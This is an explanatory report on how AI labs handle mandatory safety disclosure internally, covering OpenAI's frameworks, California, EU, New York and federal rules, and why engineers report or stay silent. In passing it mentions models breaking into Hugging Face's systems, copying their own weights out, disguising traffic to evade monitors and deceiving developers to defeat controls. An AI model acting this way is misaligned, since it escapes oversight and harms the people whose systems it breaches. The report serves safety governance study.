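# Mandatory safety disclosure inside AI labs and how it affects the decisions of engineers and managers

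## What is disclosed inside an AI lab, and how a warning becomes a decision

Mandatory safety disclosure is the duty of people who build or run a hazardous technology to tell others what they know about its dangers. Aviation and nuclear power have had such duties for decades. In artificial intelligence they are recent and fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (each law sets its own threshold). Some disclosures go to a government or the public, and others stay inside the company. Internal disclosure means passing safety information to someone else in the company who has a right or a duty to receive it. It is mandatory when a law or a binding company rule requires it.

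AI labs need mandatory disclosure because the person who sees a model misbehave seldom has the authority to stop the work. Suppose an engineer checks an overnight test and finds that the model reached the internet from a machine that should have had no connection. Who must she tell, and what happens next?

### Who does what

Research engineers train and test the models and are often the first to see odd behaviour. Their team leads set priorities and deadlines, so in practice a lead decides whether someone should spend a day investigating an odd result. Security staff monitor networks and accounts and respond to alerts. A safety review group weighs test results and safeguards before a launch. Executives decide whether to launch and how much to spend on safety work, and the board oversees the executives.

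OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, sets out fairly precisely how much power each of these people holds. Staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and describe the protections in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reviews both and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them; OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". A board committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The Safety Advisory Group can therefore only advise on a warning, and someone with the authority to give orders must still act on it. These roles come from the 2025 version of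 the framework and may change, since OpenAI is rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

That process deals mostly with planned launches. What happens inside a lab between launches is less settled. This includes the engineer's overnight test and internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws to describe a generic developer, then looked for the owner of each safety task. They found that someone had the authority to widen a deployment, but they found no named owner for incident reporting or for the power to pause, restrict or reroute an AI system's work.

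Carlucci and colleagues note that owners may well exist without appearing in public documents. At OpenAI, though, the gap seems to have been real. In July 2026, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company promised to clarify who may pause affected work and who may approve restarting it.

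### Four instruments, and who requires them

Safety information moves through a lab in four main instruments. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write it before a launch or another large step, for the people who must approve that step. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have a history in safety-critical industries. OpenAI commits to something similar in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company intends to meet its legal duties. It commits to writing down why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail.

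The people who must contain the damage use an incident report to learn what happened, and others later use it to prevent a repeat. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both harm events and near misses, and distinguish both from hazards, which are conditions that have not yet led to any event. Under the narrower definition, the engineer has found an incident even if no harm resulted, because the model acted outside its permitted bounds. At OpenAI, an employee's report can trigger the incident response plan, as can automated monitoring, user complaints and calls from regulators or the press. Staff then judge whether the event qualifies as a safety incident,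 how severe it is and which teams need to know.

Even when nothing has gone wrong, executives, boards and regulators also need to know how dangerous the company's models are. A risk report gives them a periodic written assessment of those dangers. OpenAI, for instance, has committed to deciding every six months whether the assessment of its most capable models needs updating.

The internal reporting channel lets employees raise concerns outside their line of management at any time, often anonymously. It is for those whose manager hasn't acted on a concern, or who are afraid to tell their manager. Its usefulness depends on whether staff trust it to protect them from retaliation for raising a concern.

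Whether a duty comes from a law or a company rule determines who can change it and who can punish a breach. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a law firm's summary of the California law, lists four duties for certain frontier developers. They must publish a safety framework, post a report before offering a new model to outsiders, send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report to that office what the law calls critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the material sent to the state from public-records requests and provides for civil penalties. OpenAI, by contrast, treats its *Preparedness Framework* as a statement of its own approach, which may go further than the law and which the company can revise.

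All four of these duties require disclosure outside the company. A developer cannot tell the state about an incident that no employee or monitor brought to its attention, so it also needs a duty to report internally. The two kinds of reporting can conflict. Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. An engineer will write more frankly for a colleague who wants to fix the fault than for an official who can fine her employer.

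### Safety culture and the argument over reliability

Even a well-designed form works only if people fill it in honestly. Whether they do depends on safety culture, the shared habits and beliefs that determine how an organisation treats danger when nobody is checking. Part of this culture is psychological safety, a team's belief that its members can admit errors or raise doubts without punishment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that a strong culture in safety-critical engineering includes independent checks, constant monitoring and real incentives to find failures early. It advises auditors of AI companies to check whether the company actively looks for hidden faults before they cause an incident, not just whether it has a policy.

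High-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technologies with far fewer accidents than their complexity would suggest, appear to manage this unusually well. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) is the classic description, based on long periods aboard American aircraft carriers. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the obligation to halt flying if something looks wrong, without asking a superior. Nobody penalises him if he is mistaken. Many people in different parts of the ship also listen to the same safety-critical exchanges and speak up when something departs from routine. By the time of the paper, the crew of the *Enterprise* had set the gear that catches landing aircraft about a million times, with no recorded setting error that cost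 an aircraft. The Navy did not log errors that were corrected in time, so we cannot tell from its records how often those listeners saved a plane.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned findings like these into advice for managers in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). The organisations they described dwell on small failures, distrust simple explanations and let the person who knows most decide in an emergency, regardless of rank. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (2003) described this last practice as decisions migrating down to the lowest level that can carry them out.

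The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that anyone can organise such reliability. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he looked at systems that are complex, so that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. He called serious accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the design. Extra safeguards make the systems more complex. Better management does not remove the accidents, he argued, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need central control and strict procedure, and no organisation can fully have both.

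Aircraft carriers seem to partly answer Perrow, since their crews switch between strict rank and near-equal footing. But the reliability researchers chose organisations that had already succeeded, so their cases cannot show how often the same habits fail elsewhere. Perrow's claim also has a weakness, because even a long run without disaster cannot refute it. In an AI lab, better internal disclosure may catch many failures that build up over days or weeks, but it will help least with those that develop faster than people can respond.

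### The six steps a warning must survive

For the engineer's discovery to stop anything, someone must first notice the connection in the logs. Someone must then recognise it as a safety matter and not as a faulty network setting, and report it. Whoever receives the report must sort it correctly; this is triage, the sorting of reports by seriousness to decide which get attention first. Next comes escalation, which means passing the warning up to someone with authority to stop or change the work. Finally, that person must act. The chance that a genuine danger leads to action is the product of six probabilities:

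P(action) = P(noticed) × P(recognised, if noticed) × P(reported, if recognised) × P(sorted correctly, if reported) × P(passed up, if sorted correctly) × P(acted on, if passed up)

Each factor is the probability that a warning survives one step, given that it survived every earlier step, so multiplying the factors does not assume that the steps are independent. If each of the six steps works nine times in ten, the share of warnings that get through is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so even a lab that is good at every step loses almost half of its warnings. If one step works only three times in ten and the other five stay at 0.9, the share falls to about 0.18.

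A reform also achieves the most when it improves the weak step. Raising that step from 0.3 to 0.9 triples the chance of action, while making any one of the other steps perfect raises the chance only from 0.18 to 0.20. A rule that makes everyone file reports will therefore change little at a company where reports pile up unread. These numbers are illustrative, since labs do not appear to publish success rates for any of the steps.

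| Step | How a warning fails there | Instrument that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | No monitor covers the test, or nobody reads the log | None directly; this depends on monitoring |
| Recognised | Staff take it for an ordinary bug | Safety case, if it lists what would undermine the argument |
| Reported | The observer keeps quiet or tells only a friend | Incident report; internal reporting channel |
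| Sorted correctly | A responder rates it as minor | Incident report with fixed severity levels |
| Passed to someone with authority | It stops with a manager or an adviser | Risk report; internal reporting channel |
| Acted on | The decision-maker waits, or accepts the risk without giving a reason | Safety case and risk report, if someone must justify going on |

The product describes one observer and one warning. Suppose three engineers see the same log, and each has a 0.9 chance of success at each step of noticing, recognising and reporting a problem. If they act independently, the chance that at least one report arrives rises from 0.73 to 0.98, and the chance of action rises from 0.53 to 0.71. More observers can hardly raise the chance of action further, because every report still goes through the same triage, escalation and decision. Colleagues also are not fully independent, because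 they share an idea of what is normal, and each may assume that another has already reported the problem.

Repeating a warning also helps if the attempts are independent. Four independent attempts, each with a 0.18 chance of success, would give a 0.54 chance that at least one succeeds. But a warning that failed because of a bad sorting rule will probably fail the same way next time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert on 27 June. Another team had seen related behaviour a month earlier.

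The formula also leaves out time and false alarms. Carlucci and colleagues warned that a delay in monitoring or intervention can make a correct response useless, which matters when an AI agent can take many actions while a person reads one message. A lab could bring the values for the early steps close to 1 by reporting everything, but that would overwhelm the people who sort the reports with false alarms.

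Another remedy is to shorten the chain, as on the carrier deck. A sailor who can halt flying himself needs only to notice, recognise and act. If each step has a 0.9 chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.73, compared with 0.53 for the longer chain. OpenAI has moved slightly in this direction since July. Under a rule announced in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe automated alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

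### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of these duties inside an AI lab. The direct evidence is mainly documents the companies wrote themselves, and published rules are the most common of these. They show who should do what, but are poor evidence of what people actually do. Outside scoring of the rules has the same limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25 per cent for speak-up culture, because the framework refers to a policy on raising concerns but guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. That is a fair criticism of the text, but OpenAI's engineers might feel more or less free to speak than the score implies.

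A company's account of its own failure is more credible where it admits something embarrassing. OpenAI conceded that some early signals should have triggered a faster response in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and it had little to gain by inventing that. But the company chose what to include, and in late August it was still reviewing how its staff had handled those signals.

Independent investigation would be better, but so far it has concentrated on the models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the safety of AI systems, published a 91-page analysis of the models' behaviour in the same events. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough inquiry needs, among other things,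 the ability to interview staff. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's word about what employees knew and when.

Older industries have much longer records, and some have inspectors with legal powers to collect them. But the famous cases can be narrower than they look. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the early reliability research studied parts of larger organisations, and a flight deck may not resemble the rest of the Navy. How well a finding applies to an AI lab probably depends on which step it concerns. Research on why people keep quiet should apply reasonably well, because engineers everywhere can fear for their careers. Research on sorting warnings is less reliable here. A carrier crew learned what a bad landing looks like over thousands of landings, whereas staff at an AI lab may be looking at behaviour that, as OpenAI found in July, fits none of the usual categories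 of safety or security incident.

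## The laws and company rules that require disclosure

Laws on frontier AI specify which outsiders must receive safety information, but they mostly let companies decide how that information moves internally. California, for example, gives a developer 15 days to report a serious event to the state. To meet that deadline, an engineer has to tell someone about the event, and that person has to realise that the law applies. Companies write their own rules for this internal reporting, and California's law makes some of those rules binding.

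California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already apply to developers, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table sets out the main duties these laws impose. It draws on the enacted California text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and on *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff by Kodama and Chen (2026).

| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives it | Deadline |
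|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| California: transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The public | No later than the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| California: summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
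| California: critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| EU: model report | Signatories of the Code of Practice | European AI Office | For each covered model; update if the grounds for accepting its risks no longer hold |
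| EU: serious incident report | Signatories of the Code of Practice | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| New York: incident report | Frontier developers | The state | 72 hours |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. All covered developers must report safety incidents within 15 days, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones, so a smaller developer that fails to report faces no fine under that clause. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the threshold.

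The framework requirement affects a company's internal work more than any other disclosure duty. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. Kodama and Chen explain that a large developer's commitments in its framework are legally binding, so a company that promises to review every severe alert within a day can face a penalty for taking a week. But the company chooses what to promise, and its lawyers have good reason to prefer vague commitments.

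The California Legislature's bill history shows that an earlier draft of the bill required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The draft also required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, and the auditor had to send the attorney general a summary of the findings. The enacted law contains neither requirement. Without an auditor, the attorney general will probably learn that a company has broken its own framework only if an employee comes forward or an incident exposes it.

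The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A manager who has to approve statements on these subjects therefore has a reason to ask engineers whether they are true, although the rule may tempt some managers not to ask. A company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

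Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel for staff who manage these risks, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. No other provision of SB 53 specifies who inside the company must see a safety concern.

The narrowest part of the law is its definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
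- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

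Only the deception clause applies without actual harm, and it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. If the engineer's model reached the internet from a machine that should have had no connection only because someone had set up the network wrongly, the model deceived nobody, and the company would have nothing to report to California. If the model had disguised its traffic to avoid a monitor, the company's own employees would still have to decide whether this demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

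The deadline has a similar problem. The 15 days run from when the developer "discovers" the incident, but the law does not define discovery. It could mean the day the engineer read the log, or the day three weeks later when a lawyer concluded that the event met the definition. Under the second reading, a company with slow internal channels would have more time than one with fast channels. A cautious company would count from the first sighting, especially since the first report can be short and the developer can amend it later. The report needs only the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

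### The European Union's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models from attack and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets out specific steps for meeting these duties. According to Kodama and Chen, the safety duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means and may face more requests for information.

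The European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026. Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The theft of model weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. A company might therefore have to report a theft to the EU within five days but never have to report it to California.

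After the first notice, the Code also requires the company to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must set out the chain of events, the root cause, any patterns in the company's monitoring data and the corrective measures. To write one, someone has to recover the logs and ask staff what they saw and did. A company can complete California's short form accurately without that work, so it seems more likely to learn something about itself under the European rule.

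The Code's most unusual commitments concern risk culture. Signatories promise to let staff openly challenge decisions about risk, maintain channels for raising concerns, give risk teams enough resources and keep those teams independent. They also promise to give risk staff incentives to estimate risk correctly. That could affect bonuses and promotions, which matter more to engineers day to day than reporting forms do. But breaches of these commitments would be harder to prove than a missed deadline, because a regulator would need interviews and internal messages to show that a manager discouraged dissent.

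Under the Code, companies are also expected to say who is responsible for what. OpenAI makes its US operating company responsible for complying with California's law and an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. An engineer in California might therefore discover something that the directors in Ireland need to know, but her ordinary chain of command wouldn't lead to them, so the company has to connect her with them.

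### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 in most respects, but Kodama and Chen note that it requires developers to write more detailed frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

The shorter deadline will probably matter more inside a lab. A team with 15 days can investigate first and call the lawyers in the second week. Under a 72-hour deadline, the report on an event discovered on Friday evening would be due by Monday evening, so the company needs someone on call over the weekend who can judge whether the event is reportable. A developer that operates in both states will probably build its routine around the shorter limit.

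Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists Illinois, California and New York among the states whose safeguards Democrats in Congress want to protect from a weaker federal law.

### How OpenAI turns the duties into a routine

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. It is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the one that the EU Code requires. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the older *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

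The state can therefore penalize the company for breaking a promise in the new, binding framework, but probably not for breaking one that appears only in the old framework. The boundary is unclear because the new framework refers readers to an appendix of the old one for details of who approves a launch. A court might have to decide whether ignoring that appendix breaches the new framework.

OpenAI has an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The company describes the plan's scope as broad, with definitions chosen to help staff make operational decisions as well as to match the law. Once staff have classed the engineer's overnight test as an incident, a response team contains the problem and investigates its cause, scope and impact. The company separately analyses whether any law requires a report and, if so, gathers the necessary facts from the investigation.

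This arrangement helps engineers because they can speak up without knowing how SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk. An engineer who had to decide whether an event was legally reportable would often decide wrongly or wait until she was sure.

However, the public description gives no severity levels, internal time limits or job title for the person who makes the first judgement. Some incidents may fall under a separate cybersecurity plan, so either team could plausibly be responsible when an AI agent breaks into a computer. OpenAI says it "may" carry out a retrospective after the investigation "if needed", so it could skip the retrospective without breaking its promise.

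The framework is also unclear about some unreleased models. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might circumvent oversight. A model that misbehaves during training, before anyone uses it, does not clearly belong to either group.

OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the framework, which the Safety Advisory Group, several senior officers and executive leadership can propose. Material changes go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the Irish board, and the company publishes them with reasons within 30 days. It reassesses the whole framework at least once a year. It promises to write and carry out a plan to fix the problem if it finds that it has not been following the EU Code.

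The six-monthly check on model reports has exceptions too. OpenAI will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The exception for a model about to be replaced saves duplicate work, but it could postpone a correction while people are still using the old model.

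Anthropic's main rulebook for severe risks is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic and Google have signed the EU Code, so its incident deadlines and risk-culture commitments bind all three companies. California also imposes the same duties on every large developer. The companies can still handle a report differently before it reaches a regulator, because no law sets severity levels or specifies who must be on call.

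### What falls below the triggers

Suppose a model tries to copy its own weights to an outside server, but a network filter blocks it and no harm results. California's definition covers this near miss only if the model used deception and the event demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The European categories concern disruptions, breaches and harms that have happened, so they probably would not cover a blocked attempt. Yet the company would learn a good deal from the attempt about what the model will do when a filter fails.

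Misbehaviour during training is in much the same position. California sensibly exempts labs from reporting deception in a test designed to elicit it, because having to report every successful test would give them an incentive to run fewer. The results may still reach the state in the quarterly summary of risk from internal use. But that summary covers the company's own assessments, so the state will not hear about something odd an engineer sees unless someone includes it in one.

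Some findings fall just short of a threshold. OpenAI sorts the danger of losing control of a model into three tiers. In Tier 1, the model deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. In Tier 2, it can "reliably" evade detection across many kinds of evaluation. A model that evades its monitors one time in ten is somewhere in between, and even occasional success could be an important warning. OpenAI says most of these tiers are exploratory, and that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. That practice would cover some of the doubtful cases.

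California's law has no built-in way to lower the threshold for what counts as a critical safety incident. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to revisit that definition on its own initiative.

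A company can require staff to report all of these events internally, and OpenAI's broad incident plan may do so. It is unclear from the plan's public description whether near misses count.

### Narrow and wide triggers

The usual case for narrow triggers begins with cost, but that argument is much weaker for incident reporting under SB 53, which applies only to companies that can afford to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that inconsistent state rules fall especially hard on smaller businesses. His group has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate concerns state AI laws in general, and Broadband Breakfast's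 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that it rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

Overload is a better argument for a narrow rule. Suppose a lab has 1,000 unusual events in a year, ten of them early signs of serious danger, and state officials have time to investigate 50. A narrow rule might produce 20 reports, including three of the dangerous events, and officials could investigate them all. A wide rule would produce 1,000 reports. If officials picked 50 at random, they would find an average of 0.5 dangerous events (50 × 10/1,000). If they could sort the reports well enough to include eight of the ten in their 50, the wide rule would do far better than the narrow one. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that how wide a rule should be depends on the skill and staffing of whoever receives the reports.

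The other main concern is secrecy, because a precise account of how a model escaped its controls could help a rival or an attacker. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests and limits access to reports on internal use to officials with a specific need to know. From January 2027, the state will publish an annual summary without names. This protects the companies, but engineers at other labs will learn little from anonymous totals about faults they may be about to repeat.

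The case for wide reporting triggers is that serious accidents are much rarer than their precursors. If one containment failure in 100 injures someone, a rule that requires reports only after injuries produces, on average, one report for every 100 failures. The other 99 go unreported, though they could have shown which safeguard was weak. A wide rule is also easier to follow, because the person who sees a problem can report anything strange and leave the classification to someone else.

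These arguments are weaker inside the company than outside it, because colleagues already have access to the secrets and can ask the engineer what she meant. It therefore makes sense to require staff to report widely inside the lab and the lab to report more selectively to the state. OpenAI's plan roughly does this. But SB 53 directly requires only the reporting to the state, and wide reporting inside the lab depends on what each company chooses to put in its framework.

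### Where federal policy stands

The United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to report safety incidents, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* describes American policy as a mix of such industry pledges and executive orders.

The administration has been more active in trying to limit state laws. In December 2025 an executive order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge them. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent before it died in the state Senate. The bill's Republican sponsor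 plans to reintroduce it.

The debate in Congress is largely over whether a federal law should replace state requirements or add to them. A discussion draft by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have required incident reporting and independent audits. It would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

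In July 2026 the two introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a new official in the Commerce Department would receive incident reports and license the organisations that assess developers. The summary's definition of a critical safety incident includes access to or theft of model weights, and loss of control, without mentioning an injury. If the bill's full wording matches, it would cover events that California's law leaves out. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. One clause would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

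Anthropic circulated a competing draft bill, which Politico first reported in October. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a November summary by the law firm Baker Botts, says the draft would require developers to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

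Yeni Şafak says Anthropic's draft bill contradicts the company's statement in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The draft contradicts that statement only if it is too weak to count as a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Other safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

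On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws that offer more protection, though Broadband Breakfast noted ten days later that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Trahan may be able to proceed without him when the new Congress meets in January.

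SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is equivalent or stricter. If Congress set a reporting deadline longer than New York's 72 hours, a lab would still have to meet New York's deadline under a federal minimum like Trahan's. Under a full override, the lab could drop that deadline and slow its internal process to match the federal one.

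## Why engineers report problems or keep quiet

The deadlines in these laws only work if someone inside the company speaks up first. An engineer who finds that a model reached the internet overnight probably doesn't want to hide it. But she has other work due, the cause may be an ordinary network fault, and her team lead may ask why she spent the morning on it. Whether she tells the lead or files an incident report depends largely on what she expects to happen if she does.

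### The engineer's choice

One can write her choice as a comparison. She reports the problem if

p × V > e + d + b

Here p is the chance that someone acts on the report, and V is the value she places on the fix, including her concern for anyone the model might harm. She weighs these against e, the effort of writing the report; d, the delay to her own work; and b, the blame and embarrassment she expects.

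Suppose an engineer would give up 40 hours of her own time to see a fault fixed, but thinks there is only a one in five chance that anyone will fix it if she reports it. Reporting is then worth 8 hours to her. If the report takes two hours, delays her other work by four more, and the prospect of looking foolish bothers her as much as eight hours of extra work, the drawbacks add up to 14 hours and she keeps quiet.

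Few people do this sum consciously, and the figures are made up. But it shows why a conscientious person might say nothing, because she bears all the downsides of reporting while most of the benefit goes to other people.

A reporting duty adds a cost to silence. Let c be the chance that someone later proves she knew about the problem, and F the penalty she would then face. She now reports if

p × V + c × F > e + d + b

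If the penalty is as bad as losing 100 hours and the chance of proof is one in ten, the duty adds 10 hours to the left side and she reports (18 against 14). If the chance is one in a hundred, it adds only one hour and she stays silent. An employer could compensate with a penalty ten times as harsh, but that would discourage anyone who hesitated from reporting at all, because a report after two days of silence would also be a confession that she had broken the rule.

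It is hard to prove that an engineer knowingly kept quiet about a problem, because a log may show that she opened a file but not that she understood it. A duty to respond to an automatic alert is much easier to check, because the alert leaves a timestamped record. California fines the company rather than the engineer, so she faces only whatever penalty her employer has set.

A duty to report can also work without any threat. It may reduce embarrassment, because "The policy says I have to file this" is easier to tell a team lead than "I think your project is dangerous". If the rule also requires someone to answer the report, action becomes more likely. The engineer in the example would report if the embarrassment disappeared (8 against 6) or if the chance of action rose to one in two (20 against 14).

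### Blame and futility

Amy Edmondson, who studies teams at Harvard, found evidence in a 1996 paper that blame affects whether people report errors. Hospital units with the most highly rated nurse managers had more recorded drug errors, although she had expected better-led units to have fewer.

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of Edmondson's paper, reports that trained investigators counted drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals for six months, using daily chart reviews, visits and confidential staff reports. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Edmondson surveyed the staff separately. Units where staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher error rates. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. A second researcher, who had seen neither the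 error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place.

Units with better managers still had more recorded errors after Edmondson adjusted for how ill the patients were, which makes it less likely that those managers simply had sicker patients. She concluded that staff in open units were more willing to report errors. The best support for this is that coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but a correlation of 0.31, which was not statistically significant, with errors that chart reviewers also found. We would expect this difference if good managers mainly affect what people admit. With only eight units, though, it could be due to chance, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors someone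 detected.

Units in the same hospital differed sharply in how they treated mistakes. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, one nurse in a punitive unit recalls that she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". Managers in the open units discussed their own mistakes with staff. An AI lab with one company-wide reporting rule should probably expect similar variation between teams, since engineers will learn from their own team lead what happens to people who report problems.

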